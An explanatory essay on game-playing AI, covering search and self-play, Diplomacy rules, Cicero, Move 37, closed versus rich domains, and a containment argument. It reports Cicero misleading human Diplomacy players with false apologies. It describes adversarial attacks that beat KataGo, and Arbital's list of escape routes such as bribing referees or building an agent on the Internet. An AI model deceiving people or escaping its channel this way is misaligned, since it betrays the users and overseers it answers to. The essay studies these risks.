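# Game-playing AI, from chess and Go engines to agents that negotiate in natural language

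## The games and the programs that play them

AI researchers have long used board and card games as test problems, because a game has fixed rules, a clear result and strong human players to measure a program against. Programs now beat the best professionals at chess, Go and poker. Newer programs play Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, in which players spend much of their time making agreements and deciding whether to keep them.

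Two programs, AlphaGo and Cicero, surprised people in very different ways. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol so unconventional that onlookers suspected an operator's error. Move 37, as it is now known, helped AlphaGo win the game. In 2022 Cicero, a program from Meta, played 40 online games of Diplomacy against people who did not know that one of the players was a program, and sent them 5,277 messages in English. Its developers had tried to make these messages match its plans, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls it "largely honest", but it still misled people. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that after a move that an ally would resent, it would often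 apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time.

AlphaGo's surprising play changed the position in one game, while Cicero's messages changed what people believed about the player they were dealing with. The most obvious explanation is that Cicero could write any sentence, whereas a Go program can only place stones. But some of the difference may come from Diplomacy's seven players, alliances and simultaneous moves.

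### How a program chooses a move

The oldest technique is search. The program works out which positions its legal moves would lead to, then the possible replies, then the replies to those, and picks the move whose consequences look best. The possibilities multiply quickly. If every position offered thirty legal moves, looking four moves ahead would mean considering 810,000 positions, and a game of chess lasts far longer than four moves. So a program has to stop searching well before the end of the game and skip most moves altogether.

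A value function is a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a given position. It lets a search stop early and use the estimate instead of playing out the rest of the game. A policy is a probability distribution over actions in a given situation. A search that follows a good policy can skip most moves and concentrate on the few likely to matter. In most recent programs, both are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to fit examples.

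The examples can come from records of human games, or from self-play: training in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. DORA, a Diplomacy program that Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained without any human games, shows how the pieces fit together. It starts with random networks. At each position the policy network proposes candidate actions for every player. The search looks one turn ahead, scores the resulting positions with the value network, and computes an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies from which no player would gain by departing alone. The copies mostly play from that equilibrium, with an occasional random choice among the candidates so that they see new positions. Training then pulls the policy network towards the equilibrium and adjusts the value estimate V by this rule:

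V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r(s) + γ Σ σ(a) V(f(s, a)) ]

Here s is the position, a is a joint action (one choice by each player), f(s, a) is the position that follows, and σ(a) is the probability of a in the equilibrium. The sum runs over all the joint actions considered. The term r(s) is any reward at s, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far a single update moves the estimate. Each update moves the estimate for a position slightly towards the average estimate for the positions one turn later. Because the score at the end of a game is known, reliable values spread backwards from there over many games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, learned by a similar loop, but it searched more deeply and trained its value network to predict the final result of each game.

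Self-play can lead a program to play very differently from humans. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, a member of the AlphaGo team, describes how a later self-play version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered over 40 days of training the corner sequences that human players had refined throughout the history of Go. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own.

A language model, which comes from a different line of research, is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by making such predictions repeatedly, so its basic skill is imitation. A model trained on messages between Diplomacy players will produce the kind of messages those players send, whether or not the message helps to win. Cicero combined a language model with a planner built from search, a policy and a value function.

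### Opponents and partners

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games: whatever one player gains, the other loses. In such games a player can, in principle, do without any knowledge of the opponent. Write u(p, q) for a player's average result when that player follows policy p and the opponent follows policy q. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite games of this kind

max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q)

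The left side is the best average result the player can guarantee even if the opponent knows p and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest average result the opponent can hold the player to. The two are equal, and in a balanced game, which favours neither player, both are an even score. So there is a policy that does not lose on average against anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy plays each option a third of the time.

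Self-play can find such a policy because a copy of the program can learn to exploit any weakness in the policy, which training then removes. However, a program that always switched to the best reply to its own last policy could cycle endlessly, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DORA uses regret matching, an equilibrium-finding algorithm whose average policy over all rounds provably converges in two-player zero-sum games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given a suitable algorithm and enough computing power and memory. Real programs only approximate this, but the result explains why a Go program can play strange moves without harm, since its opponent does not have to understand them.

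A program that cooperates with people has to follow conventions they understand. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A program trained only with copies of itself will settle on one side, but nothing in its training can reveal which side people use. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case. Agents that learned from scratch to cooperate over an open communication line would almost certainly not arrive at English, and they would then do badly with an English speaker. More computing power would not help, because the code they invented would already work well among themselves.

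In a mixed-motive game, players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Diplomacy is one, even though it is zero-sum across all seven players, who divide a single win among them. With more than two players, two can gain together at the expense of a third, which is enough to make alliances worthwhile.

### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, each of the seven players controls one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A power may keep as many units (armies and fleets) as it controls supply centres. Russia starts with four centres and the others with three each, which leaves 12 unowned. A player who controls 18 wins outright. Otherwise the survivors may agree to a draw, and researchers then usually score each player by the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares.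 Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get about 66%, 23% and 11%. An even share among seven players is about 14%, a useful baseline for judging a program's results.

Every turn of Diplomacy begins with talk. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players may say anything they wish, in private if they like, and no agreement, spoken or written, is binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the players reveal their orders at the same time. The game uses no dice. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the way to get ahead as "a mix of teamwork and betrayal".

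A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water. All units are equally strong and a province can hold only one, so one unit's attack on another fails without support. A supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength to that of another unit, which may belong to a different player.

An example shows how this affects the value of a promise. Austria has an army in Vienna and wants Bohemia, which a German army is holding. Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which borders both Bohemia and Vienna. No other unit is near enough to matter. If Austria attacks alone, the attack is one against one and neither army moves. If Italy orders its army to support the move from Vienna to Bohemia, the attack is two against one, and the German army must retreat or leave the board. So Austria cannot take Bohemia this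 turn without Italy, and Italy gains no province by helping.

Austria has to offer something in return, but until the orders are revealed it can only offer a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues use a similar bargain to illustrate how Cicero works. Austria asks for Italian support into Bohemia, Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return, and Austria replies that it has already ordered its unit in Serbia to provide it. All orders are revealed at the same time, so neither player can wait to see whether the other has kept its promise.

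Italy might break its promise by leaving its army where it is, and Austria would waste a turn. Or Italy might have made a second, secret agreement with Germany for the German army to leave Bohemia. Austria's army then moves into the empty province, leaving Vienna, a supply centre, undefended, and the Italian army moves in from Tyrolia. All these orders are legal. Austria's order is the same whether Italy helps, does nothing or takes Vienna, so the result depends on whether Austria was right to trust Italy. The official rulebook treats broken promises as a normal part of the game. In one of its diagrams, a Russian player who has promised to leave Prussia orders the army there to hold, which blocks two German units.

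In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely in private. In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, they exchange no messages and have to work out one another's intentions from the orders alone.

### Self-play without words

Researchers can use no-press Diplomacy to check whether self-play goes wrong only when language is involved. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. With seven players, its results depended on which programs it played with. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program built on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but that a single DORA underperformed against six programs built on human games. Weak play is unlikely to explain this, since DORA did very well among its own copies. The better explanation is that DORA had learned conventions through self-play that the other programs did not share.

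The same thing happened in games against people. In their 2022 work on no-press play, Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with one program and six humans in each game. DORA averaged 13%, roughly an even share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Two versions of a newer program, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third. Diplodocus also trains by self-play, but it is penalized during planning for straying from a model of how humans play. Each program played only 50 games, so the margins of error are wide, and the researchers do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The 14-point gap between DORA and the stronger Diplodocus is clearer, at nearly three times its standard error.

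Self-play can work in games with more than two players. It was enough for superhuman play in six-player poker, possibly because, as Bakhtin and colleagues suggest, poker gives players few chances to cooperate. DORA had trouble because Diplomacy players need partners, even when they exchange no written messages.

### From Deep Blue to Cicero

The best-known game-playing programs appeared over a span of 25 years. The dates are for each program's decisive match or main publication.

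- 1997: Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov in a match that the article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* compares with AlphaGo's own.
- 2016: AlphaGo became the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, "a decade before many experts thought possible", in the words of DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*.
- 2017: Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds hidden cards.
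- 2018: AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play.
- 2019: Pluribus defeated professionals at the six-player version of the same poker game.
- 2022: Diplodocus came first in the tournament of no-press Diplomacy.
- 2022: Cicero averaged 25.8% in full-press Diplomacy, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and is the only program on this list that played by writing sentences as well as by making moves.

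## What it means for a game's options to be enumerable

A computer could in principle list every sentence up to a given length, and some games without words allow so many moves that no computer could list them all in practice. Calling a Go program's options limited and Cicero's unlimited is therefore too simple, and a more careful comparison has to start with what the rules of a game supply.

### A closed game

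A closed game is a game whose rules fix every legal action and the effect of each on the game. In their paper on DORA, Bakhtin and colleagues describe Diplomacy in the notation of stochastic games, a standard formalism in game theory. A slightly simplified version also covers chess, Go and checkers. It has four parts:

- a set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- for each state s and each player i, a finite set A_i(s) of legal actions;
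- a transition rule f, which takes a state s and a joint action a (one legal action by each player) and gives the next state, f(s, a);
- a set of final states, with a payoff u_i(s) for each player i in each of them.

When players take turns, as in chess, the player who is not moving has only one action, to wait. In games with dice or shuffled cards, f gives known odds for each possible next state instead of a single next state.

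In tic-tac-toe, a state is an arrangement of noughts and crosses on nine squares. The legal actions are the empty squares, and the transition rule is that the player's mark goes in the chosen square. The game ends when someone has three in a row or the board is full, and the payoffs are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The transition rule for Go is nearly as short. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) defines a string as a connected group of stones of one colour, and a liberty as an empty point next to it. A move puts a stone on an empty point, then removes every enemy string that has no liberties, and then any of the player's own strings that have none. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The rule requires no judgement, so two people who apply it to the same position and move will always get the same result.

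A state must include everything the rules refer to, which can be more than the pieces on the board. In Go, no move may recreate an earlier position, so the state must include all earlier positions. In chess, it must include whether each side may still castle and how many times the position has occurred.

### Listing the moves and searching the game

An agent's action space is the set of outputs it can produce at a given moment. The space is enumerable if the rules let us list all its members. A game is closed if every action space in it is enumerable and every action has a fixed effect. It may still be impossible to search a closed game to its end.

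Searching to the end means computing the exact value v(s) of each position, instead of the estimate that a learned value function supplies. For a two-player zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board, the calculation runs backwards from the final states:

v(s) = u(s), if the game is over at s

v(s) = the maximum of v(f(s, a)) over the legal actions a, if the first player is to move

v(s) = the minimum of v(f(s, a)) over the legal actions a, if the second player is to move

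Here u(s) is the first player's payoff. The nine squares in tic-tac-toe can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer finishes the calculation almost at once. The value of the empty board is a draw. The article *Cognitive uncontainability* on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI alignment, points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies.

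The work grows very quickly for larger games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a game has about b^d possible move sequences, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of the game. For chess, b is about 35 and d is about 80, which gives roughly 10^123 sequences. For Go, b is about 250 and d is about 150, which gives roughly 10^360.

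| Game | Possible positions | One player's options on a turn | Searched to the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | under 20,000 | 9 at most | yes |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | about 8, if there is no capture | from the starting position |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | about 35 | no |
| Go | 2.1 × 10^170 | about 250 | no |
| No-press Diplomacy | no figure | often over 10^20 | no |

All five games are closed. Their rules determine the legal actions and the effect of each combination of actions, so the games differ only in size.

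Checkers is the most instructive case because it went from unsolved to solved. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their programs worked backwards from the end of the game, finding the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, each time using the earlier results. This produced a database of exact results for 39 trillion positions. Other programs worked forwards from the start, looking for lines of play that led into the database.

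The forward search took only about 10^14 computations, far fewer than the number of positions, because a proof can leave out most positions. To show that Black can always draw, the programs need only one good Black move in each position they reach, but they must consider every White reply. As a result, checkers is only "weakly solved": the result from the starting position is known, along with a strategy that achieves it. If the opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win. A game is "strongly solved" when the result of every possible position is known, as in tic-tac-toe. Strongly solving checkers would have required a database of 5 × 10^20 entries, which Schaeffer and colleagues considered impractical.

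A game's legal actions and their effects depend only on its rules, but whether anyone can search the game to the end depends partly on the available hardware and search methods. Both changed during the checkers project, while the rules stayed the same. The team first took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to build the database for positions with up to eight pieces. When they started again in 2001, it took a month. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to stay unsolved for a long time without new technology, but solving it would not make it any more closed than it is today.

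### Counting positions without listing them

Nobody has listed the legal positions of chess or Go, but counting them doesn't require a list. A Go position is legal if every connected group of same-colored stones is next to at least one empty point. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, and about 1.2% of them are legal. On a two-by-two board, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal, which is easy to check by hand.

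Counting legal Go positions by checking one arrangement at a time is already impractical on a six-by-six board. Tromp and Farnebäck instead scanned the board point by point, recording only the colours along the edge of the part they had covered, which stones on that edge still lacked a liberty, and which of those stones were connected. Two partly filled boards that match in these details can be completed in the same ways, so the program can treat them as one. This method produced the exact count for the full board, a 171-digit number, in January 2016.

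The number of legal chess positions has only been estimated. Tromp's post *On the number of chess positions* describes how he and Peter Österlund analysed a random sample of a million candidate positions and found 56,011 legal ones. Scaling up, with a small correction for duplicates, gives an estimate of (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10^44 at 95% confidence.

Even a game with few rules and few positions can be played in an enormous number of ways. The 57 positions on the two-by-two Go board allow 386,356,909,593 different games, because players can visit the positions in so many orders.

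### The list inside AlphaZero

A program needs some way to represent its options, and AlphaZero's is a fixed list. For chess, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, the policy network's output is a block of 8 by 8 by 73 numbers, or 4,672 in all. The 8 by 8 part identifies the square from which a piece moves. The other 73 are the ways to leave it:

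- 56 moves in a straight line, in any of eight directions and over one to seven squares;
- 8 knight moves;
- 9 moves in which a pawn reaches the last row and becomes a knight, bishop or rook. It becomes a queen on any other move to that row.

In any given position almost all of the 4,672 entries are illegal. The network may give some of them a positive probability, so the program sets those to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one:

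p′(a) = p(a) / Σ p(b), where the sum runs over the legal moves b

In a chess position with 35 legal moves, removing the illegal moves from the list discards more than 99% of it. The list has 11,259 entries for shogi and 362 for Go, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

The number 4,672 comes from an engineering choice. The researchers also tried a different layout for chess and shogi, with almost the same results and slightly slower training. But any layout would have to cover the same legal moves, because those come from the rules. AlphaZero also uses the rules during search to determine which position follows each move, when the game is over and who has won, so it had to learn which moves are good but not what they do.

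### Orders in no-press Diplomacy

Diplomacy without messages has no such compact list. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) defines an action as a complete set of orders, one for each of a player's units. Each unit has 26 valid orders on average, and the choices multiply, so a player with three units has about 26 × 26 × 26, or 17,576, actions. A player with 17 units, the most possible before winning, has about 10^24.

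*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) reports how many legal combinations of orders the seven players had between them on each turn of 21,831 human games. On the first turn there are about 2 × 10^22, since the 22 units have roughly ten legal orders each. The median for a movement turn was about 6 × 10^45, and the largest was about 2 × 10^64. Many of these combinations lead to the same position. If Italy supports a move that Austria never makes, for example, the support has no effect.

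With this many possible actions, a program can easily miss a good one. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France would be strong except that exactly two of Austria's possible actions drive a French unit out of Tyrolia. A program that tried Austrian actions at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding either. DORA therefore starts from actions that already look good, picks a random place on the map and tries new legal orders for the player's units around it. This works better than random sampling because an action made by slightly changing a good one is much more likely to be good than an arbitrary set of orders.

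The action space of no-press Diplomacy is enumerable, even though no program can write out all the options on a busy turn. Anyone can check whether a set of orders is legal, and a simple procedure would eventually produce every legal set. Anthony and colleagues note that the moves and the rules completely determine the next position. No-press Diplomacy is therefore a closed game, although each turn offers far more options than a turn of Go.

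### Rich domains

The definition of a closed game covers only what happens in the game. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same distinction with a thought experiment in *Logical game*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment. In "logical" chess, the universe consists of a chessboard and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds annoying the opponent, switching pieces when the opponent isn't looking, and sabotaging the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated.

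Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if we cannot easily use its known mechanics to set absolute limits on what can happen or which goals someone could achieve. He arranges examples on a spectrum, from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the Internet to the real world.

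A domain is rich only if it meets both conditions. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an introductory explainer, joins them with "or" and gives chess as an example of a game too large for us to find the best strategies, which would make chess rich. But Yudkowsky says that logical chess is not rich, which only makes sense if both conditions are required.

Logical Go clearly meets the condition about size, but it fails the condition about limits because the rules allow firm conclusions without any search. A stone can appear only on an empty point. A game must end, since every stone played has to produce a new position, the number of positions is finite, and two passes in a row finish the game. Similarly, in chess, a bishop never leaves the squares of its own colour, and a player can never have more than nine queens. These guarantees hold against any opponent because they follow from the transition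 rule, not from an estimate of how the opponent will play.

In logical Go, we know every possible result in advance, and the worst that can happen to a player is a loss. That seems to be the limit that matters for a question about harm, even though we can't set limits on everything of interest. Winning is surely a goal of interest, and in most positions nobody can prove whether Black can force a win.

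Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go on the spectrum, which fits this reading. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares and a known best strategy, so its position must come from the players and the room they are in, not the size of the game. A real Go program also runs on a physical computer and plays against real people, so the guarantees of logical Go apply to it only to the extent that it can't affect anything except through its moves.

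### Why counting messages does not help

Language models build text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and writes messages of exactly 30. The number of possible messages is

50,000^30 ≈ 10^141

Free text is enumerable if the vocabulary is fixed and messages have a maximum length. A computer could list every possible message in order, just as it could list sets of Diplomacy orders, although most of the messages would be nonsense. With the vocabulary and length limit considered here, there are about 10^29 times as many legal positions in Go as possible messages. Messages would have to be 37 tokens long to outnumber the positions.

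That comparison is a little unfair, since it sets the options for one message against all the positions of a whole game. A Go program has at most 362 options on any move, and a model writing 30 tokens has vastly more. No-press Diplomacy is a fairer comparison because its options also multiply within a single turn. A message of four tokens, about the length of "I will support you", is one of roughly 6 × 10^18 possibilities, while a Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible actions on a turn. The orders outnumber the four-token messages, but the rules determine the exact result of any combination of orders and no comparable result for a message.

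In the earlier example, an Austrian attack with Italian support drives the German army out of Bohemia, regardless of who is playing or what they think of one another. But no rule determines whether Italy believes Austria's promise of support in return, ignores it or shows it to Germany. The rules don't determine the effect of a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question either, even though the sender has only two options.

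Messages can be added to the formal definition by treating the conversation so far as part of the state. The transition rule then gives every message a fixed effect, which is to add it to the transcript. But this leaves out the effect the sender cares about, which is what the reader believes and does next. The rules of Go don't fix the opponent's reply either, but it has to be another move on the board. A person who reads a message in Diplomacy may respond with an order that follows the rules, but the rules don't limit what else the message may lead the person to think or do.

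## Why a surprising move stays on the board

On 10 March 2016, in the second game of the match in Seoul, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. It played the move on the fifth line from the edge of the board, although Go players learn early to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line.

Dharna and colleagues give accounts of Move 37 from two people who worked on AlphaGo. David Silver, who was in Seoul, says the move broke every rule Go players learn and formed a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. Marc Lanctot was watching from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the games. Baker knew both Go and AlphaGo's technology well, but the move surprised him, and he stopped talking for a moment. He then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it,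 and told the room he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

Silver was judging the move in hindsight, and both men had reason to be proud of it, so their surprise is easier to trust than their praise, and more useful. The people in London knew the rules and could see the whole board. With 36 stones already played, there were about 325 empty points, so any of them could have listed every place AlphaGo might play next. The list would have included move 37, but nobody would have picked that move.

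### Predicting the result but not the moves

Arbital uses Deep Blue to explain why this kind of surprise is hard to avoid. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess at least as well as it does, by making the move they predicted it would make in their position. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must fail to predict some of its moves. Arbital calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who remarked that writers face the same problem when they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

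In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

The proof only rules out predicting every decision. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance, and in Go they do much better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared millions of professional players' moves with the choices of KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and found that about 40% matched. Someone can also predict all of a program's moves easily by running a copy of it. But anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can also play as well as Deep Blue,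 so this case fits Arbital's argument.

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could predict that it would play to win and would usually succeed. A program that plays random legal moves is also hard to predict move by move, but anyone can predict that it will lose. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as having "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

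There are two very different ways to predict the outcome of a game. Suppose that a program follows policy p and its opponent follows policy q. Then, in a game whose rules guarantee that it ends,

Pr(the program wins) depends on p and q

Pr(the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss) = 1, for every p and q

We can predict from the rules alone that a chess game will end in a win, a draw or a loss, but we need evidence about how well Deep Blue plays to say that it will probably win. The first prediction is the one that matters for safety, because it holds even for a program that nobody understands.

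### The containment argument

A contained hazard is a possible harm that cannot reach beyond the game, however the agent plays. The argument that a Go program poses only contained hazards has four premises:

1. Only legal moves take effect.
2. The rules fix the effect of each legal move on the game.
3. Nothing outside the game responds to the program's moves as anything other than moves.
4. The program has no other channel, meaning no other route by which its output affects anything.

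If all four are true, the program can only change the position on the board, and every game ends in a result listed in the rules. Even a move that surprises every expert can then lead only to one of those results.

The argument is valid, so any weakness must be in its premises. The rules of a closed game define the legal moves and their effects, but they can't guarantee that a program has no other way to act, or that people will treat its moves only as moves. Both depend on the particular machine and its surroundings, so someone has to check them each time.

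### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

If the rules limit the damage, they should do so even when a program fails badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) produced such failures by training programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. During a game, the attacking programs "can only place stones or pass, like a regular player". The attacking programs' advantage came from training, when the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect its internals.

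In self-play, a program searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. Wang and colleagues instead trained an attacker that used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and learned only from its own turns. The attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered stray stones across the area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed as though the game were over, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules KataGo was using, it got no points for most of its territory because of the stray stones. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change,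 the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the entire ring. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, a setting the researchers estimate is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo's value function put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

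The attackers play Go so poorly that human amateurs beat them. Arbital points out that a program can be unpredictable without being smarter than us if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to explore. That seems to be what happened here. Many enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Once the attack had been found, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

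KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The existing attacker soon stopped winning. After more training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program.

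- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers kept adding such positions, but a new attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 search steps. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version 91% of the time at 512 steps with a trick that didn't involve a ring. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, then couldn't recapture because the move would have repeated an earlier position.
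- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, won 81% of its games at 512 steps.
- **A different kind of network.** Other top Go programs have the same weakness, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five of them: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. All of them use convolutional networks, which process a board through small overlapping patches. Tseng and colleagues built a strong program around a transformer instead, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It also lost to ring attacks.

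With the type of network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions like these. *ResTNet* (2024) reports more promising results with a network that interleaves convolutional and transformer parts. The ring attack, which previously had an average success rate of 70.44%, works significantly less often against it. However, KataGo's history suggests that a new defence should be tested against an attacker trained to beat it, because existing attackers are easier to resist.

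KataGo lost game after game, so predictions of a win based on its record were wrong. The rules still made it safe to predict that the worst result would be a loss, and that prediction was right every time. It held even when KataGo's own estimate was wildly mistaken, because bad judgement about a position doesn't change what a move does to the board.

Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences in automated trading or self-driving cars. KataGo's failures were harmless because only games were at stake. A trading program's network could have the same sort of blind spot, but its outputs are orders to buy and sell, which other people have to honour.

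### What human players learned from the programs

However, Go programs' moves have affected people away from the board. Silver says that the idea behind Move 37 is now part of Go knowledge, and that professionals study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero invented. Shin and colleagues quote Lee Sedol as saying that AlphaGo's moves made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he had known were the right ones.

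Shin and colleagues used KataGo to compare more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021 with the best available move in each position. The quality of play barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

Players also became more inventive. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game, and after 2016 this new move tended to come sooner. To see whether new moves had anything to do with the improvement, they fitted an equation of this form:

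quality = β₁ · After + β₂ · New + β₃ · (After × New) + adjustments for the player and the move number

After is 1 for moves played since superhuman programs appeared and 0 for earlier ones. New is 1 for the move that first made a game's sequence of moves new and 0 for all others. The estimates were about 0.60 for β₁, −0.61 for β₂ and 0.52 for β₃. Before superhuman programs appeared, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average, but afterwards the gap was only 0.09. The average score rose by 1.11 points for new moves and 0.60 for other moves.

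Shin and colleagues found several reasons to think that professionals improved by doing more than memorising the programs' favourite moves. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better, as did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Moves played long after the opening improved too, even though 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21.

The improvement is measured with KataGo, so players who learned to play like a Go program would score better even if the program were wrong. The ring attack shows that KataGo is sometimes very wrong, but the positions in that attack hardly ever come up in normal play. In the positions that do, KataGo is much stronger than any professional, so most of the improvement is probably real.

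It is harder to say how much of the change AlphaGo caused. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a position depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. When a position has many strong links, a single move can affect several fights at once. Professional games became more interconnected by this measure and moved closer to the programs' own games. The increase was fastest around AlphaGo's victory, but it began in about 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start with early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone, but their evidence is mainly that the dates match.

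People treat a program's moves as lessons, and they put Move 37 on T-shirts, so the moves do have effects outside the game. But they have those effects only through what people choose to make of them, and nothing in AlphaGo's training rewarded it for changing how people play. A player who copies a bad idea from a program will lose some games of Go. The harm would be greater only if somebody used the moves for something else, such as betting on the result.

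### Chess in the real world

Arbital's list of ways to win a real game of chess further challenges the argument. Besides the bribes, drugs and violence that Yudkowsky contrasts with logical chess, it includes playing a move especially likely to fool this opponent, causing the opponent to forget something, promising to let the opponent win future games, and paying off the referees. The most extreme suggestion is to make some badly designed circuits act as a radio, connect to a nearby wireless network and build a smarter agent on the Internet. The last item is to achieve the purpose of winning in an entirely different way.

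Playing a move to fool a particular opponent is compatible with all four premises. Wang and colleagues' attackers beat KataGo this way. The other methods all need something that an ordinary chess program lacks. Bribing a referee requires a way to communicate with the referee, and switching the pieces while the opponent looks away requires an arm. A human player could cheat in these ways but refrains for other reasons, such as honesty or the fear of getting caught.

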